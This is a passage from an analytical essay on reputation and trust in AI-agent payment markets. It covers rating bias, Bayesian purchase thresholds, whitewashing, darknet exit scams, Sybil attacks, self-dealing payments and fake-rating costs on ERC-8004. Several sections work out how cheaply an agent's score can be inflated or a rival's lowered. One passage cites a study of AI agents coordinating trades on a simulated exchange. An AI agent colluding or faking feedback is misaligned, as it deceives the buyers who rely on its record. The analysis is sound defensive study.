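These formulas treat ratings as a fair sample of deals, which they weren't on human platforms. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011 US buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of 44 million eBay transactions but opened a formal dispute over 1%, so at least six in ten disputes produced no negative rating. The article suggests that saying nothing was easier than risking harassment or even a lawsuit from the seller over a complaint.

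A missing rating can be informative if a prospective buyer knows who tends not to leave one. Suppose a seller delivers properly in 80 deals out of 100, satisfied buyers leave a rating 60% of the time, and cheated buyers do so 20% of the time. The seller gets 48 good ratings and 4 bad ones, so 92% of its ratings are positive. Of the other 48 buyers, who left no rating, 16 were cheated, or one in three, compared with one in five of all buyers. In this example, a missing rating is weak evidence of cheating, and a formula that ignores it overstates the seller's reliability.

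Dellarocas and Wood applied this kind of reasoning to eBay data in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*. They estimated how deals had really gone from every combination of praise, complaint and silence from the two sides, and from which side wrote first. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008), they estimated with their most detailed model that buyers were satisfied 78.9% of the time, much less often than the public ratings suggested.

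Agents have a different reason for not posting ratings. The principal pays a network fee for each rating, while other buyers get the benefit. The median fee was about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, several times the one-cent median purchase on x402. But a developer can program an agent to rate every purchase, good or bad, which no platform ever got people to do. If enough buyers did this, the bias from missing ratings would mostly disappear.

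On eBay, a seller could retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one in return. *Engineering Trust* (2012) describes the repair of a feedback system with this problem. One way to prevent retaliation is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or run out of time. ERC-8004 instead publishes each rating immediately, under the rater's address. A seller can't rate a buyer that has only a wallet and no registry entry, but it can recognise the wallet and refuse to serve it again. A buyer that depends on one good data source may therefore prefer not to complain.

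Ratings also tend to drift upwards. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the work on one marketplace, attributes at least 35–45% of the rise to raters lowering their standards rather than to better service. The proposed explanation is that raters dislike hurting sellers, and a rating hurts a seller if future customers read it as bad. Once most sellers have five stars, four stars looks like a complaint, so a mildly disappointed customer gives five to avoid doing harm, which makes five stars mean a little less. Raters were candid in a new kind of feedback while the marketplace kept it private.

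It isn't clear whether software will inflate ratings in the same way. Scores on Ethereum cluster at 100, but those on BNB Smart Chain are mostly between 70 and 80, and those on Base cluster both at 100 and near zero. Too few of these ratings are linked to a purchase to settle the question.

Biased ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones if the bias affects everyone similarly. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay's internal data that allowed for selective reporting and inflated scores. They found that after 25 transactions, a buyer could correctly identify the seller's type with over 95% probability. But rated agents on ERC-8004 averaged only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, and nobody has estimated the bias in those ratings.

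### Deciding whether to buy

Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a good deal and loses 10 from a bad one. If *p* is the chance that the deal goes well, its expected gain is *p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

The seller with 8 good deals out of 8 has a beta score of 0.90, just below the threshold of 10/11. A ninth good deal would bring the score exactly to the threshold, and a tenth would raise it above. The seller with 98 good deals out of 100 passes easily despite the two bad ones, and the buyer can expect to gain about 0.68 from its next deal with that seller.

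A newcomer's score starts at 0.5, which fails this rule, so if every buyer followed it, no new seller would make a first sale. Gatta and colleagues avoid the problem in their model by giving newcomers a small track record at the start. In a real market, some buyer has to buy from a new seller before its record justifies the purchase, preferably for a sum the buyer can afford to lose.

The buyer can do better than the beta score if it knows something about the sellers in the market. Suppose half are honest and never cheat, and the other half cheat at random in 20% of their deals. Even the cheats deliver 80% of the time, so a stranger's first deal goes well with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, slightly too low for the buyer to accept. After one clean deal, the chance that the seller is honest rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.556. The next deal then goes well with probability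 0.556 + 0.444 × 0.8, or about 0.911, so one clean deal is enough.

Now suppose the next order is large enough that any dishonest seller would certainly cheat on it, with gain and loss in the same proportion as before. The deal goes well only if the seller is honest, so the chance of honesty itself has to exceed 10/11. After *n* clean deals that chance is

1/(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

It is 0.903 after ten clean deals and 0.921 after eleven, so the buyer needs eleven.

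That number depends heavily on what share of sellers the buyer believes are honest. The buyer needs 21 clean deals if it believes one seller in ten is honest, but only one if it believes nine in ten are. How often cheats steal on small orders matters even more. If half the sellers are honest, as before, the buyer needs 45 clean deals when cheats steal on 5% of small orders and 230 when they steal on 1%.

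If cheats never steal on small orders, a buyer can't identify them from any number of small deals. A clean deal is then equally likely from a cheat and from an honest seller, so the chance that the seller is honest stays at 0.5 however many deals it completes. After ten thousand clean deals the beta score is 0.9999, and a buyer that relied on it would expect to gain almost 1 from the large order. The buyer's actual expected result is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. Cheats have a reason to wait, because a better record brings larger orders. Time decay doesn't help, because the record contains no bad deals.

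A more careful buyer would count only deals of a similar size, because twenty honest 50-dollar deals are good evidence about a 50-dollar order and a thousand one-cent deals are hardly any. An ERC-8004 rating has no field for the price. The buyer could look up the price through the proof of payment, but more than 99% of ratings don't have one. Ramji and colleagues rank sellers by settled payments instead of ratings. Those records include the amounts, though a payment alone doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied.

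### Spending limits that grow with the record

A buyer can limit what it risks with each seller, starting low and raising the limit as good deals accumulate. This protects the buyer without requiring it to work out which sellers are honest.

A buyer can cap its total loss to a seller by raising its limit only as fast as it gains from that seller. Suppose a good deal gains the buyer 10% of the price and a bad one loses the whole price, the same ten-to-one ratio as before. The buyer starts with a limit of one cent and, after each good deal, raises it by the amount gained. If it always buys up to its limit, the limit grows by 10% each time, reaching one dollar after 49 good deals and ten dollars after 73. Whenever the seller cheats, the buyer loses the full limit, but all except the first cent is money it gained from earlier deals with this seller, so its overall loss is at most one cent.

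This works for one buyer using its own records. If a thousand buyers share a public record and each raises its limit because of the others' good deals, the seller can cheat all of them on the same day, before any complaint appears.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose a payment contract that limits the total. Agents extend trust to each other in amounts of money. A buyer can pay a seller only if enough unused trust leads from one to the other, either directly or through other agents. In their example, agent E pays agent C five units, relying on E's trust in B and B's trust in C. The contract sends the payment and reserves five units on both links, so that no other payment can use the same trust in the meantime. E's rating then decides what happens to the reserved trust:

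- After a good rating, the contract frees both links and adds five units of direct trust from E to C.
- After a neutral rating, it frees the links and adds nothing.
- After a bad rating, it permanently removes the five units from both links, so B's trust in C shrinks along with E's trust in B.

If E writes nothing before the deadline, anyone can have the contract treat its silence as neutral. This would be slightly generous to the seller in the eBay-style example above, where a third of silent buyers had been cheated. A new seller can get its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so a cheat pays as much as that trust lets it steal. At any moment, honest agents together can lose no more than the total trust they have extended to dishonest ones.

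That limits losses, but a buyer can still lose more than it has gained. Each good purchase adds its full price in new trust, so a buyer that always spends up to its limit can double the limit each time. If the limit starts at one cent, it reaches $10.24 after ten good deals. By then the buyer has spent $10.23 and, at 10% a deal, gained about a dollar. If the seller then stole a $10.24 payment, the buyer would be down roughly nine dollars. Raising the limit more slowly would protect the buyer better, but honest sellers would wait longer for large orders.

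The contract is also expensive for small purchases. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on simulated payments and on a network built from Ethereum transactions, and estimated that approving an ordinary payment would cost between 4 and 21 cents. That may be acceptable for a ten-dollar order, but to buy a diesel price for one cent, the freight company's agent would have to keep its own list of limits instead.

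Those limits would cover only the payment. The agent also needs to limit the size of any customer's quote that depends on a figure from a seller it has barely tested.

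## Cheating and starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, a diesel seller that invents its prices will get bad ratings, but it can escape them by registering again and pointing the new entry at the same server.

Whitewashing limits how much bad ratings can hurt a seller, because a seller with a bad record can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The better buyers treat newcomers, the less a bad record hurts a cheat. Treating newcomers harshly gives sellers more to lose by cheating, but it also hurts honest newcomers.

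### The dues that newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how harsh a market has to be. Its model is a repeated game in which many players meet in random pairs each period, and each one either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. At the end of each period a share *α* of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for 1/*α* periods on average. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but any player can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer.

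If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep players honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule last period, and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. A player that breaks the rule gains 1 now but loses 2 next period, when its new partner cheats it. Breaking the rule therefore isn't worthwhile as long as no more than half the players leave each period. If new names are free, the rule fails, because a player can cheat, change its name, meet another trusting partner and cheat again.

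Under collective punishment, everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and then everyone cheats forever. A cheater gains nothing by taking a new name, since nobody cooperates with any name. But a single malicious player, or an honest one that makes a mistake, ends all cooperation. Punishing everyone for a limited time doesn't work either, because in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

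The rule that still works when agents make mistakes puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Veterans with clean records cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates but the veteran sometimes cheats it. This discourages veterans from cheating each other, because a cheater would have to change its name and be treated as a newcomer again.

The dues only have to be large enough to remove that temptation. Let *q* be the share of periods in which veterans collect them (a public random signal tells everyone which periods these are). A veteran that cheats another gains 1. It is still in the market next period with probability 1 − *α*, now as a newcomer. In a period with dues it then loses 2 if it meets a veteran. If it meets another newcomer it loses 1, because it could have collected dues itself under its old name. Newcomers make up a share *α*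 of the players, so, leaving out rare mistakes, cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − *α*) × *q* × [2(1 − *α*) + *α*] ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ 1/[(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)].

If players stay for ten periods on average, *α* is 0.1 and veterans have to collect dues 58% of the time. Each time they do, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, a net loss of 1 for the market. Average earnings per period fall from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.947.

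The 5% loss falls mostly on players that don't stay. A newcomer can expect to lose 1.05 in dues, slightly more than it would otherwise earn in its first period. As a veteran it collects about 0.06 per period from later newcomers, so over an average stay it gets back about half of its dues. A player that leaves after one period gets nothing back. The market's loss grows with turnover, reaching 14% at *α* = 0.25. Above about *α* = 0.38, even cheating every newcomer isn't enough to deter veterans from cheating.

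Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Players have to earn enough more as veterans than as newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. Charging newcomers only after periods with unusually frequent cheating, so that more of the burden falls on the guilty, would not deter cheats. Mistakes happen all the time, so one more act of cheating barely changes the count, and no player would expect its own cheating to trigger the charge. The gap between newcomers and veterans therefore has to be there all the time, and the least wasteful way to create it is to transfer earnings from newcomers to veterans.

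Letting newcomers trade only small amounts at first is less efficient in this model, because they lose business that nobody else gains. That counts against the growing spending limits described in the previous section. A buyer may still want those limits because they also protect it from incompetent sellers, which the model doesn't include.

Newcomers' dues take many forms in practice. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait until their cheques clear. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sends their cards first. A discount wastes less than cheating because the buyer gains what the seller gives up, but it can still keep good sellers out if it pushes the price below their costs.

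### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee for each name would serve the same purpose as dues. In the game with *α* = 0.1, a fee of 1.11 is enough, since a cheat gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being in the game to pay it. The market could share the fees among existing players, so no money leaves the system. But that pays people to stay after they have lost interest, and players who expect to leave soon won't get their money back.

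If the market keeps the fees instead, some players can't afford to enter. Friedman and Resnick consider a market where wealthy players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. The fee has to reach 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating every period, but a poor player earns only about 10 in its whole stay, so it never joins.

Their preferred remedy is a name that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and issues one name per "arena", which might be a single market or a group of them. Using such a name is voluntary, but players distrust anyone without one, so honest players take one. Cheaters then can't escape a bad record by changing names, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they have earned trust.

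A calculation called a blind signature lets the intermediary approve a name without learning whose it is. It works like signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The applicant writes its chosen name in the letter, seals the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon copies the signature onto the letter. In practice, the letter is a cryptographic key. An intermediary could still guess who holds a name by watching which new one appears right after it signs, so holders should wait a random time before using theirs.

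This would let agents be verified while giving up less privacy. The freight company could prove that it has only one name in the market for diesel prices without showing competitors who it is. It could still get a second name through a second company. In a larger arena, a bad record follows a cheat into more trades, but outsiders can also connect more of an honest company's purchases.

### When a good record is worth cashing in

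In Friedman and Resnick's game, a veteran's deals are no bigger than a newcomer's, whereas in Gatta and colleagues' model, a better record brings an agent more business and so more to steal.

An agent's business per period, *v*, runs from 0 to 1 and grows with both its score and the depth of its record. In their numerical examples, *v* is the square root of score times depth. An honest agent earns *fv* in fees and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. A cheat takes *θv*, pays a re-entry cost *κ*, and restarts with a small amount of business, *v*₀. (The model also allows for stakes, which a later section covers.)

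The model is easiest to solve when records change so slowly that only cheating moves them. An agent then compares two amounts:

- Staying honest is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*), as in the first section.
- Cheating is worth *θv* − *κ* + *β* × (the value of starting again).

With *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and *v*₀ = 0.01, a newcomer earns 0.0006 per period by being honest and 0.007 − *κ* by cheating and restarting every time. It therefore cheats if *κ* is below 0.0064.

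Now let *β* = 0.9 and *κ* = 0.05. Newcomers stay honest, so starting again is worth 0.0006/0.1 = 0.006. For an agent with business *v*, honesty is worth 0.6*v* and cheating is worth 0.7*v* − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.006, or 0.7*v* − 0.0446. Cheating is worth more when *v* is above about 0.45. The agents with the best records therefore cheat, while small agents stay honest because they would pay 0.05 to steal very little. To keep an agent with *v* = 1 honest, *κ* has to be at least 0.7 + 0.0054 − 0.6, or about 0.105.

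With *β* = 0.95 and *κ* = 0, the pattern reverses. Newcomers cheat every period, and starting again is worth 0.007/0.05 = 0.14. Honesty is worth 1.2*v*, and cheating is worth 0.7*v* + 0.95 × 0.14, or 0.7*v* + 0.133. Cheating is now worth more only when *v* is below about 0.27, so agents below that level cheat repeatedly and established ones stay honest.

| *β* | Re-entry cost *κ* | Agents that cheat (*v* from 0.01 to 1) |
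|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | All |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Those above 0.446 |
| 0.9 | 0.1054 | None |
| 0.95 | 0 | Those below 0.266 |
| 0.95 | 0.0064 | None |

The switch comes at *β* = 1 − *f*/*θ*, about 0.914, the break-even point from the first section. Below this point, an agent gains more by stealing each unit of business than by keeping it, so only the re-entry cost deters cheating. Because that cost is fixed, it deters agents less the more they can steal. Above the break-even point, keeping the business is worth more, so only agents with little to lose cheat.

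The model charges the re-entry cost *κ* only to returning cheats, but a real registry can't tell them from newcomers and would have to charge everyone. At *β* = 0.9, the fee that keeps the largest agents honest equals 176 periods of a newcomer's honest income. The newcomer's whole honest future is worth only 0.006, so it wouldn't enter. At *β* = 0.95, the necessary fee is about half of what a newcomer can expect to earn, so it could afford to enter. Entry fees work best when agents are patient, which is also when the fee can be small.

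These thresholds rest on strong simplifications. A restarted agent stays at 0.01 forever, which overstates the cost of cheating. If scores and depth instead update by a tenth each period and every rating is perfect, a new name reaches 36% of full business after 10 periods and 62% after 20 under the paper's formulas. Honest work also costs nothing in the slow limit, because a better rating wouldn't change the score. Buyers in the model never adapt, and they keep sending business to well-rated agents even when those agents are certain to cheat. The model also assumes that every theft damages the record, no honest agent gets a bad rating by accident, and each principal runs one agent at a time. The next section covers the problems that arise when a principal uses many names at once.

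### What the full model adds

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for records that change and quality that costs money, using a grid of 300 scores by 300 depths. They kept the same *θ* and *f* as above and set *κ* = 0.05. None of these values comes from market data.

With *β* = 0.9 and records that update by 0.1% per period, the computed boundary between honest and cheating agents nearly matches the one the formula gives. It moves away from the formula as the rate rises to 1%, 10% and 20%. At the faster rates, a better record makes cheating more tempting in some parts of the range and less tempting in others. The rule that large agents cheat and small ones don't is therefore reliable only when records update slowly.

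The researchers also measured the share of combinations of score and depth at which cheating is profitable. This share shrinks as *β* rises from 0.925 to 0.95 and 0.975. They plot the shares without giving the numbers, but in the slow limit the shares can be calculated from the thresholds. They are 48% for *β* = 0.9 with *κ* = 0.05, and 26% for *β* = 0.95 with *κ* = 0.

The share is generally larger if a cheat can keep its old name and accept a bad rating than if it has to restart. With the time decay of the previous section, for example, one theft lowers a perfect score only to 0.9. If the agent also keeps a full record, its business falls from 1 to √0.9, or about 0.95. It has stolen 0.7 and lost about 5% of its trade, so it has no need to start again under a new name. Buyers would have to treat proven theft as much worse than one bad rating.

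Agents that never cheat put in less effort as their score rises, because further improvement brings in less extra business, but more effort as their record grows longer, because a good score is then worth more. Under the chosen costs, however, no agent can afford top-quality work, because it costs 0.125 per period and even the busiest agent earns only 0.06 in fees.

### Drug markets without courts

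Darknet markets are a real test of how reputation works when sellers can easily change names. On these websites, which run on the anonymous Tor network, pseudonymous vendors sell mainly illegal drugs for cryptocurrency and send them by post. A cheated buyer can't go to court, and the vendor can always come back under another pseudonym. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025) points out that payments are irreversible and dispute procedures limited, so buyers rely more heavily on ratings before they pay.

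These markets still did a lot of business. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, studied eight of them between 2011 and 2023 and estimated sales of 62 million dollars on Silk Road, the first large market, and 219 million on Alphabay. Most orders seem to have arrived. Espinosa (2019), in *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets*, analysed every offer on a market called Hansa on one day in March 2017. For three types of drug, the estimated chance that a random seller would send the goods averaged more than 83%. A market can keep going at that rate, even though roughly one order in six may go unsent.

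*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) uses 572,266 reviews of 1,482 vendors on Agora, a large drug market. New vendors paid about 500 dollars to open an account. Vendors with more reviews charged higher prices, whatever their rating. Among established vendors, those with high ratings charged 20% more than those with low ratings, but ratings made no difference to new vendors' prices. Badly rated vendors tended to leave.

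Janetos and Tilly fitted a model to the cannabis sellers and conclude that the market would have collapsed without ratings. They assume that each seller's quality is fixed, so their result is about driving out bad sellers and doesn't show that ratings stopped capable sellers from stealing.

A theft by a market's operators allowed researchers to measure what vendors lost by starting again. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, then the largest darknet market, disappeared with about 130,000 of its users' bitcoins, worth some $34 million. Around a tenth of its vendors moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts with no ratings. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) tracked these vendors by their PGP keys, the public encryption keys that vendors had to post with their offers.

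Before the closure, most of these vendors had ratings in the top half of the market. In their first month on Agora, their most common rating was around 93 out of 100, which was in the bottom 15%. Their prices fell gradually, by up to 9% after seven to nine weeks, and recovered after about three months, roughly as long as any new vendor needed to build a high rating. The average vendor lost about 4,800 dollars in revenue. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that being known as a good seller, rather than priced like a newcomer, was worth 1,650 dollars a week. Both amounts depend on estimated sales, and counting only reviews lowers them to 2,900 dollars and just under 900 dollars a week. The effect of ratings on price is also estimated imprecisely.

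The loss is small compared with what a vendor could steal. The study's averages imply that a relocated vendor took in roughly 7,800 dollars a week. Starting again cost 4,800 dollars plus Agora's fee, or about five days' revenue. On those numbers, a vendor that collected a week's payments in advance and shipped nothing would gain more than it lost by starting again.

A cheat who started again probably lost more sales than an honest vendor who moved, perhaps far more, because honest vendors could identify themselves to old customers while a cheat had to hide their past. Many orders also went through escrow, which made it harder to take the money without sending the goods. Ratings therefore don't fully explain why these markets were relatively honest.

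### Names carried between sites, and exit scams

The PGP key also let vendors carry some of their reputation to a new site, since a vendor that could use the same key there was very likely the same vendor. Evolution recorded "verified" sales on other markets, according to *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014-2015)* (2023). *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023) notes that the vendors who move to a new market and keep their identity are mostly successful ones with good reputations. A vendor with a bad record has a strong reason to make a new key. Linking names therefore helps honest vendors stand out from newcomers, but it doesn't stop cheats from leaving their bad records behind.

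Cuevas and Christin found that vendors with established names tended to last longer. In five of the seven markets where they could test this, vendors whose username also appeared on another market disappeared at a rate 32% to 41% lower than other vendors. In seven of the eight markets, an average rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a 33% to 64% lower rate of disappearance. But a low rating did not predict well which vendors would disappear within the next three months, and a model that also used sales and listings predicted this better.

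This is what we would expect if some vendors use their good records to cheat buyers. In an exit scam, a trusted seller keeps taking orders but stops delivering, then disappears with the money. The seller's ratings stay good until buyers notice that nothing has arrived. The survival data can't show how common this was, because vendors also leave when they retire or get arrested.

Market operators run exit scams on a larger scale. Evolution's accounts held so much money because the market had a reputation for stability and professionalism. Its administrators first blocked withdrawals and blamed technical problems. Judging by forum discussions, traders began to realise what was happening after two or three days, and the site was gone within a week. This resembles the *β* = 0.9 case above, in which the agents with the best records have the most to gain by cheating.

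Success can also shorten the time an operator expects to stay in business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* reports that Abacus went offline after police had closed the leading market, Archetyp. Abacus's administrator blamed a cyberattack and a rush of new users. The analytics firm TRM Labs thinks the administrator more likely took the money and left before the police came, since markets that reach the top become priority targets. On that account, the model's *β* fell when *v* was at its highest.

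Buyers and vendors move to other markets after each closure. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), the second most popular destination for displaced users typically grew from 5% to 8.7% of all darknet trade. Some buyers have stopped relying on the markets. Eileen Ormsby, who writes about the dark web, said in Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals* that buyers were turning to direct deals with vendors they had known for a long time, because they trusted those vendors more than any new market.

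## Fake feedback and collusion

A seller of made-up diesel prices can also keep its name and hide its bad ratings among fake good ones. If it opens twenty wallets and posts a rating of 100 from each, the next buyer sees what look like twenty satisfied customers.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for an attack in which one party poses as many. The paper dealt with peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file with several strangers in case one of them loses it. If the strangers are all the same machine, the extra copies give no protection. Ratings have the same weakness, because twenty ratings are stronger evidence than one only if different buyers wrote them.

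A market could test whether two identities are separate by giving each a task that uses up resources, such as a hard numerical puzzle. Douceur proves that this helps only a little, because a party with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a thousand participants. Unless the market tests every identity at the same time, even a weak computer can pass as any number of participants by solving the puzzles one after another.

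Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones doesn't work either. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, a cheat that already has three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. Even a cheat without accomplices can get 1,000 identities accepted if 3,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can show a different identity to each group of three.

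Douceur concludes that a large network needs an authority that ties each identity to one party. The authority can be indirect, such as the body that allocates internet addresses. Friedman and Resnick's intermediary, which gives each person one name, would also be such an authority. ERC-8004 has none, and the only resource it requires from a rater is the network fee.

### Ways to falsify a record

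The simplest fraud is inflating one's own agent's score. The ERC-8004 contract bans owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the caller's address, so an owner can put a little money in a new wallet and post ratings from it. One extra wallet may be enough, because the contract lets the same address rate the same agent repeatedly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found a reviewer on the Base blockchain that had rated a single agent 1,181 times.

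A competitor can also lower a rival's score by posting bad ratings. It doesn't have to buy anything first, and the ban on rating oneself doesn't prevent this. If each principal had only one name, with one vote per name, a competitor could post only one bad rating per rival, and that rating would look exactly like a complaint from a disappointed customer.

In self-dealing, a seller fakes sales rather than opinions by paying itself from another wallet, then reusing the money. With x402, the seller usually doesn't pay the network fee, because the facilitator covers it. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments in their data for about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times and then all stopped within the same two seconds. Four other groups of wallets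 passed about $779,000 around, and none of it reached anyone outside the groups.

Most of the usual signs of sham trade don't separate fake payments from real ones between AI agents. Honest agents also pay automatically, at regular intervals and in identical tiny amounts, and a platform may legitimately fund thousands of customers' wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues still trust one sign, whether the money ever reaches an outsider, but even that can be inconclusive. One group of 337 wallets, each started with 40 or 50 dollars, made 31.6 million payments into a single account, and 98% of what the account received went back to the wallets' funder. Because a little money did leave the group, the researchers classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious. The payments could be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers.

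Self-dealing also makes it less effective to require proof of payment with each rating, because a seller that has paid itself can show a real payment.

Sellers can form a rating pact without false identities. Suppose the diesel seller and a seller of shipping schedules, owned by different people, agree to rate each other 100. Verifying identities won't stop them, because both are who they claim to be. If buyers insist on proof of payment, each seller can buy a dollar's worth of data from the other, and neither loses money.

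Payment records show few such swaps so far. Ling and colleagues measured 0.025 on a scale where 1 means that every payment link on Base runs in both directions. Rings of sellers, in which each pays the next, also look rare. But under ERC-8004, two sellers can praise each other without buying anything, and those exchanges don't appear in payment records.

A pact is also hard to prove. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a study of AI agents trading on a simulated exchange, counts behavior as coordination only if there is evidence of both a plan, public or private, and complementary actions by more than one agent. Trades that merely happen at the same time aren't enough. Researchers running a simulation can look for a plan in the agents' private messages, but a buyer in a real market sees only the ratings.

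### What it costs to move a score

Suppose the registry capped ratings at 100. (It doesn't, so one absurd number can move a mean anywhere.) A seller has *n* ratings with mean *m* and wants to reach a threshold *τ*. After *k* more ratings of 100, its mean is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*), which reaches *τ* when

*k* ≥ *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*).

A seller with 20 ratings averaging 85 therefore needs 20 × 5/10 = 10 top ratings to reach 90. It needs 40 to reach 95 and 280 to reach 99. At Base's median fee of $0.0027 per rating, 280 ratings cost about 76 cents.

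Lowering a high score takes far fewer fake ratings than raising it, because a zero is much further from the mean than a 100 is. Lowering the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ* takes *n*(*m* − *τ*)/*τ* ratings of zero. After its ten fake ratings, the seller has 30 ratings averaging 90, and two zeros are enough to bring its mean back below 85. A seller that wants to beat its competitors may therefore find it easier to lower their scores than to raise its own.

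*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* applied the formula for top ratings to real agents, using only tags that seem to run from 0 to 100. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed one top rating to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer, and over 60% could reach 95 with five. These agents' averages are easy to raise because they have so few ratings. For example, an agent with two ratings averaging 85 reaches 90 with a single rating of 100.

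The median cost of this was therefore the fee for one rating, which was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median paid agent on Base had received $0.70 through x402, 259 times the fee there.

That comparison is loose because the 70 cents is what an agent has already earned, while a cheat would care about what a better score could add. The study doesn't show that buyers respond to these scores or that anyone has lost money by trusting them. Still, if invented data costs nothing to produce, one additional one-cent sale pays for three fake ratings on Base.

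Using the median rating instead of the mean would make the score of a seller with a long record much harder to shift, because a cheat would need roughly as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. The median does little to protect a seller with two honest ratings, since three fake ones form a majority. If the system counts only one rating per address, the cheat has to open three wallets, which takes a few seconds, and pay three fees.

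The researchers recommend both changes and also want the cost of influencing a score to rise with the amount of business that depends on it. If a fixed fee were high enough to protect an agent that earns thousands of dollars, nobody would pay it to rate a one-cent purchase.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new wallet can't pay fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers looked up who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on back to a root. They flagged reviewers that shared a root as probable Sybil identities. If one address was the first funder of reviewers on two blockchains, they grouped those reviewers together.

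They then removed every rating by a flagged reviewer to see what remained:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

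On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 wallets wrote nearly all the ratings, and more than three quarters of rated agents have no others.

The method can flag honest reviewers, though. Suppose a thousand unrelated people buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets. The exchange's wallet is then their first funder, so the rule treats them as one group. The study excluded funders that are smart contracts, but it doesn't describe excluding exchanges, whose wallets are often ordinary ones controlled by a key. Ling and colleagues, who also grouped wallets by funder, did not trace links through exchanges for this reason. They add that a shared funder does not prove shared control, because platforms fund their customers' wallets too. Zhang and colleagues, citing the same percentages, call the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is a better description.

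Grouping wallets by their first funder can separate related wallets and combine unrelated ones when the funder is an exchange. The three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times got their first money from two exchange wallets, one at Binance and one at Gate. The rule would split the three into two groups and put each group with other customers of the same exchange.

A platform may also explain part of the Base result. Of the 770 ratings there that declare a proof of payment, 92.6% come from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* concludes that the proofs are worthless because anybody can fill in the field. But 669 of these ratings include a code that leads to an actual x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into one escrow account, which belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol run by the platform Virtuals. Unless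 the raters copied the codes, their ratings are tied to real payments. If the platform also set up and funded its customers' wallets, the rule would flag all of those customers, including the honest ones.

The reviewers' behavior is more convincing evidence of fake feedback than their funding. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Because the money came through a contract, the first-funder rule alone would have missed this group. On Ethereum, nine wallets with one funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked wallets wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, including 6,295 in a single day.

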